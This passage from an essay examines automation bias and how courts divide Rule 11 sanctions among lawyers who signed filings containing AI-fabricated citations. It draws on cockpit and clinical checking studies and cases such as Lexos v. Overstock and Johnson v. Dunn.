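A reviewer may also check less because the material seems reliable. Cockpit researchers call this automation bias, which takes two forms. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite better information. A lawyer who overlooks an important case because a model did not mention it makes something like an omission error, and one who accepts a model's false citation makes something like a commission error.

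*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports experiments that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran for NASA, the American space and aviation agency. In the first, 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events but failed to announce six. The students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while those without it, who had to watch the instruments throughout, missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students who had it followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

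The aid still improved the overall result, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. AI drafting could have the same pattern, improving documents on average but adding new errors where the model fails. A firm that looked only at average quality would not notice the new errors.

Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can feel a machine has taken over part of their duty. But the students answered after the task, and some may have agreed as a way to explain their mistakes to themselves.

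Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot, and both had to watch the instruments. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, standing in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Across the experiment, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and pairs did no better than individuals on either. The result may partly reflect how busy the co-pilots were, but second reviewers in offices are often busy too.

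In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots in two-person crews also made automation errors. Skitka notes that the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It shows that a trained crew can make these errors, but not how much the second pilot helped.

These people shared a task at the same time, whereas a draft usually reaches its reviewers one after another. An experiment by Cymek and colleagues comes closer to this sequential review. According to The Psychologist, they showed 42 students images of circuit boards and asked them to find defects such as cracks and soldering faults. Gizmodo reports that students who believed a competent robot had already inspected the boards found fewer defects. The robot's role was like that of an experienced colleague in a law firm. Its good record gave the students a sensible reason to look less hard, but this made them more likely to overlook the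 defects it had missed.

A reviewer may find it awkward to check a senior colleague's work at all. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown caller who claimed to be a doctor told hospital nurses to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum dose printed on its label. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar study in 1977 with a familiar drug, and let nurses talk to colleagues first, 16 of 18 did not comply. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but knowing the subject and having someone to ask probably both help a junior person to object. An associate who reviews a partner's citations has an advantage over Hofling's nurses, because the associate can look up whether a case exists without arguing with the partner.

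### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

Most of these experiments used students and machines much simpler than a language model. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested practising doctors on AI-written text. Many American clinics let patients send questions through an online portal, and some now have a model draft the reply for a doctor to edit and send. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

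PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the AI drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

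When each doctor misses two thirds of errors, adding reviewers is a slow way to make messages safe. Two doctors working independently would together miss 44% of errors. It would take eight to bring the figure below 5%, and no clinic will have eight doctors read a reply about a prescription.

The study doesn't show that AI caused the misses, because it had no second group of doctors reviewing the same drafts under a colleague's name or writing their own replies. Twenty doctors is also a small sample, and no real patient depended on the answers. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if faulty drafts are rarer in a real clinic, doctors there will have even less reason to expect an error.

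Records from real clinics look different. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real trials used few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a working portal, in which doctors had to do extra editing because the drafts contained errors and unnecessary details.

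These findings show that doctors do more than press "send". They don't contradict Biro's result, because a doctor may reject a draft for being too long, or rewrite its tone, and still overlook a wrong fact in it. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of checking, just as a tidied legal brief can still cite an invented case. Finding out how many errors reach patients requires comparing the sent messages with the patients' records.

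Offering a draft for every message also leaves staff with less attention for the drafts they send, because they must look past so many useless ones. The New York system generated drafts even for messages that needed no reply, and 80% of the messages in the logs went unanswered.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's two safeguards

Large organisations often use several safeguards in case one fails. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, had at least two that should have prevented false citations. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case in the New York bankruptcy court. According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the motion contained some 42 inaccuracies, including incorrect case citations and misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found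 them.

Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the court on 18 April, Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes his letter. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and tracked who had done so. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" on this motion. A separate citation review, which applied to all legal work, then missed the AI's errors.

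The citation review matters most here, because it could have worked even if nobody knew that a model was involved. It should also have been independent of the AI policy, because a lawyer who ignores the policy does not stop a colleague from opening the cited judgments.

Dietderich added that the review had also missed other errors, which seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. This makes it more likely that the review was hurried, partial or skipped than that convincing AI text fooled the reviewers, who would then probably have caught more of the ordinary slips. The number of errors also supports this explanation, since a reviewer who misses one error in five would leave 42 only if the document had started with about 210. An emergency motion puts everyone under the same deadline, which could have weakened both safeguards at once, but Dietderich gave no reason in the letter.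 The letter is also the firm's own account, written to a judge who could penalise the firm.

The firm's training records showed which lawyers had finished the modules, but not what they did on 9 April. Skitka's pairs experiment had already suggested that general instructions achieve little. Some students were told that they must verify all of the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Training that explained the two types of automation error and how to prevent them cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but made no difference to omission errors.

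Training can help if it explains the specific mistake, but students who knew all about it still made it more than two times out of six. After the apology, the firm re-read its other filings in the case and reported no further AI errors. The lawyers in *Lacey* should have made that kind of full check before they filed their correction.

### Making someone answer for the check

The results on individual feedback suggest that people check better if they expect to explain how well they did. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors than students who were not held accountable for anything, or who were accountable only for something else, such as working quickly.

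The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But in the study of pilots, published as *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing.

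Lawyers resemble the pilots in this respect. A lawyer who signs a brief already answers to the judge, and the threat of a further penalty may change little if the lawyer believes a colleague has done the check. Individual feedback worked in Cymek's experiments because it concerned one specific act, and each person knew whether they had done it. The equivalent in a law firm would be a record of who opened each judgment.

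### Second checks that help

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, and the results depend on how the second nurse does the check. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to hospitalised children. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 of those cases. The check was nearly always "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information, such as the calculated dose, that could influence the second nurse's answer.

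When the rules required a double check, doses that got one did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that didn't. Almost none of the checks were independent, so this result is weak evidence of how well independent checks would work. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check voluntarily. They may have given voluntary checks more attention, or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

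A randomised trial gives clearer evidence that a second person can help. Douglass and colleagues (2018) assigned emergency and intensive-care nurses to a single check or a double check as they prepared medicines in a simulation with two planted errors. One error was a vial of the wrong drug, which 54% found with a single check and everyone found with a double check. The other was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which 9% found with a single check and 33% with a double check.

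Even with two nurses checking, two thirds missed the wrong dose. Reading the label is enough to catch a wrong vial, but catching a wrong dose requires repeating the calculation. Similarly, a search exposes an invented legal case, but the second reader can catch a misused real one only by reading the judgment without relying on the first reader's summary.

Improving the handover may reduce errors as much as adding a check. The I-PASS programme trains hospital doctors to pass on information about each patient in a fixed order when shifts change. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and says what might go wrong. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points and asks questions. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied the programme's introduction at nine children's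 hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%. Handovers took no longer than before.

The study compared each hospital before and after the change and had no randomised control group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. But harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or in record-keeping less likely. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme combined training, written forms and observation of handovers, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed.

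Nobody has run an equivalent trial on legal drafts, but two of the I-PASS steps address what went wrong in *Lacey*. If the Ellis George partner had listed the unfinished tasks, he would have had to include checking the outline's citations. When his firm later took over the brief for filing, repeating the remaining tasks back to K&L Gates would probably have revealed that each firm was counting on the other to check the citations.

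## How courts assign fault among lawyers who sign the same document

Lawyers who share a case can agree on who will check the citations. If nobody checks them, an American federal judge will usually find that every lawyer who signed the document broke Rule 11, including those who trusted a colleague to do it. The judge takes the agreement into account only when deciding each lawyer's penalty.

### Two steps, and a duty nobody can pass on

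Judges decide Rule 11 cases in two steps. They first decide whether a signer broke the rule, using an objective test of whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document after a reasonable inquiry. A sincere belief that the citations were correct is no defence if the lawyer had no good grounds for it. Judges then choose a sanction for each lawyer who broke the rule, based on that lawyer's relative fault. Rule 11 limits the sanction to what will deter the same conduct by that lawyer and others in a similar position.

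Courts give little weight to a signer's reliance on a colleague at the first step, largely because of the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*. The Supreme Court held that Rule 11, as it then stood, allowed judges to sanction the lawyer who signed a baseless paper but not that lawyer's firm. It explained that the rule was meant to impress on each signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

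The nondelegable duty therefore began in Rule 11 law as a reason not to hold law firms responsible. A 1993 amendment reversed that part of the decision but left the signer's own duty unchanged. A firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

It is less clear how far a signer who makes some inquiry may rely on a colleague for the rest. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), a case in Wyoming's federal district court, eight of the nine cases cited in a set of motions did not exist. The drafter had uploaded his text to his firm's AI tool and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (motions to keep evidence out of a trial). His supervisor and the local counsel apparently never received the motions, which carried their electronic signatures, and neither made any inquiry. Judge Kelly Rankin wrote that blind reliance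 on another lawyer "can be" a breach, and that some inquiry by these two would have made it a closer call.

Rankin added that the other two lawyers could have spotted the problem without knowing anything about AI. The invented citations gave no page numbers for the points they supported, and they gave only the year for unpublished decisions, which lawyers normally cite by full date. Rankin fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

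### Five signers in Lexos v. Overstock

The most complete division of blame so far is in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing the look of a computer's cursor. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked Judge Julie Robinson to exclude his evidence.

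The lawyer who drafted Lexos's response brief ran a very small practice that mostly joined other firms' cases. He asked ChatGPT for supporting judgments. For a later draft, he asked it to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request. He pasted material from both of ChatGPT's answers into the brief without looking anything up.

Robinson listed eleven faulty passages. One cited an invented case under the docket number of a Social Security appeal that she had handled herself. Another included a made-up quotation from a real judgment, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, that courts should not exclude an expert simply for using the wrong definition. The appeals court in that case had in fact upheld the exclusion of expert evidence, partly because the expert had used the wrong definition. Some of the false material also went into a second brief that the team filed on the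 same day in July 2025.

Overstock exposed the errors in its next filing. In December, Robinson ordered everyone named in the two signature blocks to explain themselves under oath. Their answers, filed as Cooper, Joe and colleagues' *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), and her decision of 2 February set out who had read what. She publicly admonished all five lawyers, four of whom received further penalties:

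| Signer | What he read before filing | Whom he relied on | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter, from his own small firm | Wrote the faulty text | ChatGPT | $5,000 fine; removal from the case; must report himself to disciplinary bodies and file a checking procedure |
| Senior counsel at the firm Buether Joe, abroad on holiday | Neither brief | The drafter | $3,000 fine |
| Lead lawyer and managing member of Buether Joe | Neither brief | The drafter | $3,000 fine; must file a checking procedure for the firm |
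| Local counsel in Kansas | Both briefs in full on the day they were due, without checking citations | The drafter and the associate | $1,000 fine |
| Associate at Buether Joe | The faulty brief, for exhibit numbers and typing errors | The drafter | None |

The other lawyers had all relied, directly or indirectly, on the drafter, who told Robinson that he had meant to check the citations but had either forgotten or thought he had already done it. Nearly six months after the filing, local counsel still did not know whether or how the drafter and the associate had checked the briefs.

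The drafter asked Robinson to penalise only him. Two of his close relatives were dying when he wrote the brief. Robinson was sympathetic, but said he could have asked one of his co-counsel for help or the court for more time. She also objected to his claim that about 95% of the brief was human work, because all of its citations had come from ChatGPT, apart from generic references to the standard for expert evidence. After she struck the false material, three case citations remained, so Lexos lost most of the legal support for its position because of something it knew nothing about.

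The smaller fines depended on how the lawyers responded to the error as well as how much each had read. Robinson noted that the two Buether Joe lawyers who read nothing accepted no responsibility and showed no remorse. Local counsel apologised, changed his firm's procedures and gave up sponsoring outside lawyers in new cases for a year, although he still argued in his declaration that his reliance had been reasonable. Rewarding an apology makes sense if the aim is deterrence, since a lawyer who admits a mistake probably needs less discouragement from repeating it. But it also makes fines a poor measure of how much each person contributed to the error.

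### The associate who was told not to check

Robinson found that the associate, like the others, had violated Rule 11. The associate had edited and signed the brief, and a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the errors. Rule 11's objective test has no exception for junior lawyers.

At the second step, however, she considered his lack of power. His superiors had asked him only for limited edits, not a substantive review, and the drafter had 30 years' experience. She called his position "untenable" and decided that the public admonishment was enough. The new procedures she had ordered from the managing member would also protect him from being put in that position again.

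This puts most of the burden of reform on whoever can change how the firm works. But a junior lawyer in the same position must still either check a senior colleague's work uninvited or refuse to sign. Quietly looking up the citations is easier, if the deadline leaves time.

A lawyer in a similar position fared much worse in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. He drafted two motions at Butler Snow, a large firm defending Alabama's former prisons chief. A partner sent back revisions that included citations from ChatGPT. The drafter checked the revisions for grammar and typos, added them, and signed and filed the motions. Five citations were false. He told the court that he did not normally check citations added by the partner or by the head of their practice group.

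Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the drafter, the partner and the group head, disqualified all three from the case and referred the matter to the bar authorities. She did not sanction two other Butler Snow lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. One had only been copied on emails, and the drafter had added the other's name by mistake.

Both men had given a superior's additions the same light edit, but the Kansas associate was admonished and the *Johnson* drafter was removed from the case. The *Johnson* drafter was more senior and filed the motions himself, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a junior lawyer cannot easily predict from these decisions how a court will punish them for following their firm's usual practice.

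### Why a ban on AI was no defence

The Buether Joe lawyers told Robinson that their firm prohibited using AI to draft court documents, and that they had no reason to suspect that the drafter had used it. She rejected this defence because the ban did not cover co-counsel from another firm and came with no training, enforcement or citation check. K&L Gates's block on AI tools had failed in *Lacey* for the same reason.

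A more basic problem with the defence is that the lawyers broke Rule 11 by not checking the law, and they would have broken it even if a person had invented the false citation. Robinson also found it insufficient for the drafter to promise never to use AI to find cases again, because the promise did not commit him to checking anything.

A policy that requires checking can count against a lawyer who ignores it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a partner at a Texas firm had used an AI research tool whose output her firm's rules required her to verify. Judge Sharion Aycock treated the rule as evidence that the partner knew the risk, and found that she had acted in bad faith. Aycock cited *Johnson*, where Manasco had reasoned in much the same way about the partner who used ChatGPT.

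Firms usually benefit from having policies on AI use. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the errors surfaced, it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, which checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications. Manasco decided that Butler Snow had "acted reasonably" and did not sanction it, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

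### Local counsel

Judges disagree most visibly about local counsel, who often receive a finished document from a specialist shortly before it is due. The Kansas court requires a local lawyer to sign everything that visiting lawyers prepare and to take a meaningful part in the case, so local counsel in *Lexos* had to sign.

The argument for holding local counsel to a strict standard is that judges are more willing to trust a document signed by a local lawyer they know, so the signature gives false reassurance if that lawyer has checked nothing. But a client who has already paid a patent specialist may not want to pay a second lawyer to repeat the research. This is a strong reason not to require local counsel to review the arguments in full, but a weak reason to excuse them from checking for invented cases, since they can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists.

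In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises LLC* (2025), Judge William Matthewman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida called local counsel "certainly less culpable" than the drafter and fined him half as much. But Matthewman also made the two lawyers jointly liable for the fees their opponents had spent on researching and answering the faulty document, so local counsel could in principle have had to pay the whole bill. Joint liability spares the opponents from having to collect from both lawyers, but it weakens the link between payment and fault that separate fines create.

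Both sides in *Withers*, a Louisiana lawyer's suit against the city of Aberdeen over legal fees, cited invented cases in their filings. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a Mississippi lawyer whose signature was on the filings. The plaintiff's Mississippi lawyer had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but had not checked the citations. The city's Mississippi lawyer didn't know the filings were being made. He had let his colleague add his signature to earlier documents he hadn't read, and she did so again with these.

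Aycock found both local lawyers negligent but not in bad faith. She still fined them $1,000 each and disqualified them from the case. She ordered the drafters to pay $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her district for two years. She referred all four for discipline. Both clients had to look for new lawyers, and Aycock had already cancelled a trial set for March.

Other judges have been more lenient. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

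Local counsel in *Lexos* had also received the briefs late and apologised, and he paid $1,000. A late draft is a reason for sympathy, but also a warning that anyone checking it had little time. Excusing local counsel for this reason could encourage visiting lawyers to send drafts even later.

Kearney (2026) writes in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* that local lawyers in Philadelphia swear to ensure that out-of-town counsel fully comply with the court's rules. Yet on the day of that decision, apparently in the same case, a federal judge there imposed a $4,000 sanction on the lawyer who had submitted eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) mentions only that local counsel had to help circulate the ruling.

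### Lawyers who did not sign

In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a federal court in Oklahoma took the widest view of who is responsible. The judge wrote that responsibility under Rule 11 "extends to all attorneys of record", that is, every lawyer formally registered in the case. According to the Kansas court's summary, the drafter paid $3,000, a lawyer who had signed without reviewing the document paid $1,000, and a lawyer who had not signed paid $2,000. Local counsel in *Lexos* told Robinson that the *Mattox* court had also formally reprimanded the local counsel in that case and restricted their sponsoring of visiting lawyers for 12 months.

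Fining a lawyer who did not sign conflicts somewhat with the idea that the signer's duty is personal. The fine is easier to justify if that lawyer filed the document or later argued for it, because Rule 11 also covers those acts. The *Mattox* judge went further and wrote that a lawyer could become responsible through "his signature, or his silence".

Robinson quoted both of these statements with approval in *Lexos*. She also wrote that the two Buether Joe lawyers who read nothing could have avoided a violation simply by not signing. These positions are hard to reconcile. Leaving one's name off does not help if every lawyer in the case is responsible. But if only the people who present a document are responsible, firms can reduce their exposure by putting fewer names on it, and the other lawyers on the team may then lose their only reason to check it.

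Butler Snow's general counsel told Manasco that the firm had no specific policy on whose names went on a filing and left the choice to each lawyer. As a result, two people in *Johnson* had to defend themselves in court over motions they had not worked on.

These are the main penalties in the decisions compared here:

| Decision | Heaviest penalty | Lawyers who relied on someone else |
|---|---|---|
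| *Wadsworth*, Wyoming, February 2025 | $3,000 and removal from the case | Supervisor and local counsel: $1,000 each |
| *Versant*, Florida, May 2025 | $1,000 and shared liability for fees | Local counsel: $500 and shared liability for fees |
| *Johnson*, Alabama, July 2025 | Reprimand, disqualification and bar referral | Two lawyers: the same; two uninvolved lawyers: none |
| *Mattox*, Oklahoma, October 2025 | $3,000 | Non-signer: $2,000; signer who did not review: $1,000 |
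| *Lexos*, Kansas, February 2026 | $5,000 and removal from the case | Two who read nothing: $3,000 each; local counsel: $1,000; associate: admonishment only |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, June 2026 | $3,500 and a two-year bar from the district | Local counsel: $1,000 each and disqualification |
| Delaware, November 2026 | $3,000, for two lawyers | Local counsel: none |

In the table, the drafter is never penalized less than the other signers, but the penalty for relying on a colleague varies. Signing without reading cost a lawyer $1,000 in Wyoming and $3,000 in Kansas.

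### Law firms

Since 1993, Rule 11 has required courts to hold a firm "jointly responsible" for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances", but judges in AI cases have often not done so. In *Wadsworth*, Rankin observed that the rule does not define exceptional circumstances. He wrote that he could "theoretically" order the two firms to explain themselves, but chose not to. The drafter's firm had trained its staff not to use the AI tool in this way and had since added a warning to the tool. Rankin would probably have ordered similar measures himself, and he thought anything further would be excessive.

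Robinson fined no firms either, though her order to Buether Joe's managing member affects the firm indirectly. In *Lacey*, by contrast, two firms paid and no individual did.

There are good arguments for and against penalizing the firm. A firm can require a citation check before every filing, which a single associate cannot, and it can more easily afford a penalty large enough to matter. But if a firm pays even after training and warning its lawyers, it gains less from having done so. Robinson's approach of fining the individuals and ordering the firm to adopt a checking procedure avoids much of this conflict, but it depends on someone finding out later whether the firm follows the procedure.

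### Whether a judge must find bad faith

Although Rule 11's test is objective, a lawyer's state of mind can matter when a judge starts the sanctions process, as happened in *Lexos*. When an opponent moves for sanctions, the lawyer first gets a chance to withdraw or correct the document. A judge's own order gives no such chance, so some appeals courts protect the lawyer by considering state of mind.

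The Kansas court describes the disagreement in a footnote. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of bad faith in these cases, while the one that covers California ordinarily allows such sanctions only for conduct akin to contempt of court. Robinson followed her own appeals court's case law, which applies the objective test throughout. The appeals court that covers Alabama also uses the "akin to contempt" standard, but Manasco wrote in *Johnson* that she did not read it as requiring subjective bad faith.

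These differences matter most for lawyers who trusted a colleague. A drafter who pastes in unverified citations is at risk under any of the standards. A co-signer who was merely careless violates Rule 11 in Kansas, but a New York judge acting without a motion from the other side probably could not punish that lawyer under the rule.

Judges who rely on their inherent power instead of Rule 11 normally have to find bad faith. Judge Manasco had to look beyond Rule 11 because the false citations were in discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial. She held that Rule 11 does not apply to such motions and was unsure about some of the other rules, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. Two equally careless filings can therefore fall under different rules depending on the type of motion.

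The meaning of bad faith varies too. In *Versant*, Matthewman found that local counsel had not acted in "purposeful bad faith", but that both lawyers had been at least reckless. He held that recklessness was enough to justify sanctions under the court's inherent power. In *Withers*, Aycock used that power only against the drafters. One drafter said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her and found bad faith because she "knew, or reasonably should have known" the risk.

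"Should have known" usually describes negligence. If it is enough to show bad faith, the higher standard gives a lawyer who used AI little more protection than Rule 11 does. Aycock's distinction still helped the two local lawyers, who did not know that their colleagues had used AI.

### Does shared responsibility produce a check?

When every signer is responsible, a team can't arrange its work so that only the person who typed a false citation answers for it, and senior lawyers can't sign documents without risk. The drafter in *Lexos* and the partner in *Johnson* had used ChatGPT, and both asked the judge to spare their colleagues. If either judge had agreed, lawyers would still have had an incentive to sign documents they hadn't read.

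But the rule does not specify which signer should do the check, so one may rely on another, as happened in *Johnson*. The head of the practice group received the second motion on a Sunday evening and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He had looked mainly at the facts and the headings. He told the court that he would have reviewed it in more detail "if I was the sole reviewing attorney", but that the partner had already been through it.

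This sworn account describes the effect that Cymek and colleagues measured in experiments, where people who shared a checking task each did less of it. The group head faced personal sanctions under the same rules as everyone else, but this did not change how he read the motion that night. Although he had an obvious reason to play down his part, admitting that he read less carefully did not help him.

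A simple calculation suggests why the threat of a fine may be weak. A signer who skips the check can expect to pay

*e* × (1 − *c*) × *n* × *F*,

where *e* is the chance that the draft contains a false citation, *c* is the chance that a colleague will catch it, *n* is the chance that the court will notice it if nobody does, and *F* is the fine. Suppose the signer puts *e* at 10%, *c* at 90% and *n* at 50%, and the fine is $3,000. The expected fine is $15, which is far less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

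If the signer learns that no colleague has checked or will check, *c* is zero and the expected fine rises to $150. A judge would have to raise the fine to $30,000 to get the same effect from a signer who still trusted colleagues. The numbers are invented, and they leave out embarrassment, lost clients and professional discipline, which probably worry lawyers more than a fine does. But those deterrents weaken in the same way when a signer feels sure that someone else has done the check.

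A note on a draft stating who has opened each cited judgment, or that nobody has, could do more to prevent citation errors than a much larger fine. Robinson came close to this point when she criticised the *Lexos* lawyers for collectively failing to devise a checking system. Butler Snow told Manasco that it would require a review of every authority before filing to confirm that each citation exists and is accurate and relevant. Local counsel in *Lexos* promised that his firm would do its own citation check whenever it sponsors outside lawyers.

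Such procedures also address the objection that five signers should not all have to do the same research. If one of them does it properly, the document will contain no false citation for which a court could punish the others.

### What is known about deterrence

By July 2025, Manasco had concluded that reprimands and modest fines were not working. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) counted at least 144 American cases and 234 worldwide at the time. Manasco wrote that a sanction should make this misuse of AI "unprofitable", and that a fine does little if the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer. At the hearing in *Johnson*, a representative of Alabama's attorney general had said that the group head was still the state's counsel of choice. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes Manasco's view that the case called for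 "more than a fine and reprimand".

She also refused to treat the existence of real cases supporting the same legal points as a reason to reduce the penalty. A reduction would have given lawyers who were already confident about the law even less reason to check their citations. Aycock followed her on this in *Withers*.

Heavier sanctions had no obvious effect on the totals. By late November 2026, Charlotin's worldwide count was about ten times what EDRM had reported 16 months earlier. More lawyers were using AI by then, and more people were looking for errors, so the growth does not prove that sanctions failed. Quarterly numbers have fallen recently, but better models would also lower them, so the fall can't be credited to sanctions with certainty. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many lawyers file AI-assisted documents and how many of those lawyers check them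 for errors.

Individual cases give clearer but narrower evidence. One of the drafters in *Withers* apologised to Aycock at a hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March, the same lawyer filed documents containing more AI fabrications in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, and the judge there sanctioned her in April. Aycock had not yet announced a penalty in March, so this shows that a public hearing and the prospect of punishment failed to stop one lawyer, but not whether the punishment itself would have.

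Scott (2026), in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, ordered another lawyer to pay $5,000, complete "additional" training on AI and legal ethics, and provide proof of the courses he had already taken. The word "additional" suggests that his earlier training had not been enough.

Lawyers may also discount the threat because, as the Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* suggests, most of them probably think it could never happen to them. A co-signer who never uses AI has even more reason to think so, but several of the lawyers fined in these cases had never used it for legal work.

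Judges also send mixed signals. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), ruling in Delaware's federal court, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because he appreciated how serious this was. She warned that further mistakes in the case might bring sanctions. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, which saves everyone time, but it also reduces the penalty they can expect for skipping the check.

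The best evidence that being caught changes behaviour comes from local counsel in *Lexos*. In the sworn statement he gave before Robinson fined him, he said he had since checked every citation in the documents he signed, either personally or with software that compares quotations against the original judgments. He was trying to avoid a penalty, so he had reason to present himself well. He also attributed the change to learning that his co-counsel had used AI, rather than to being caught.

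## Errors that arrive from clients and contractors, or pass on to opponents and judges

The co-signers in *Lexos* and *Johnson* had relied on other lawyers, whom the judge could question and punish too. In other cases the false citations came from a client, a freelance writer or a relative who never signed anything. Once filed, the citations reach opponents and judges, who had no part in producing them but may repeat them.

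### Clients who do their own legal research

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank in London's High Court for about £90 million. Documents filed for him contained 45 legal citations, and 18 of the cited cases did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself with AI tools and other online sources, and he accepted responsibility for it. His solicitor, the lawyer running the case, admitted relying on this research without checking it, and apologised.

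In June 2025, the High Court of Justice ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister had put five invented cases into a claim against a London council. In *Al-Haroun*, the judges found it extraordinary that a solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, which clients normally rely on lawyers to do. They referred the solicitor to his regulator but did not pursue him for contempt of court, because they had no evidence that he knew the cases from his client's research were false.

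Lawyers have to rely on clients for many facts, such as what somebody said at a meeting, because the client may be the only source. The solicitor may have slipped into relying on the client for the law too, even though anyone can look up a case.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, Judge Mark Clarke suspected that the main plaintiff, who had often represented herself in other lawsuits, had used AI to write at least part of the briefs her lawyers filed. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the court penalised both the lawyers and their client in December 2025. The court dismissed the action and imposed more than $100,000 in penalties, according to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*. Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier" and wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor their lawyers had been "adequately forthcoming,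 candid or apologetic", the ABA Journal reports.

If Clarke's suspicion was right, the dismissal penalized someone who, unlike the client in *Lexos*, had helped cause the error. But Clarke had to rely on people he did not find candid to infer who wrote the briefs, and a client who had merely trusted her lawyers would also have lost her claims.

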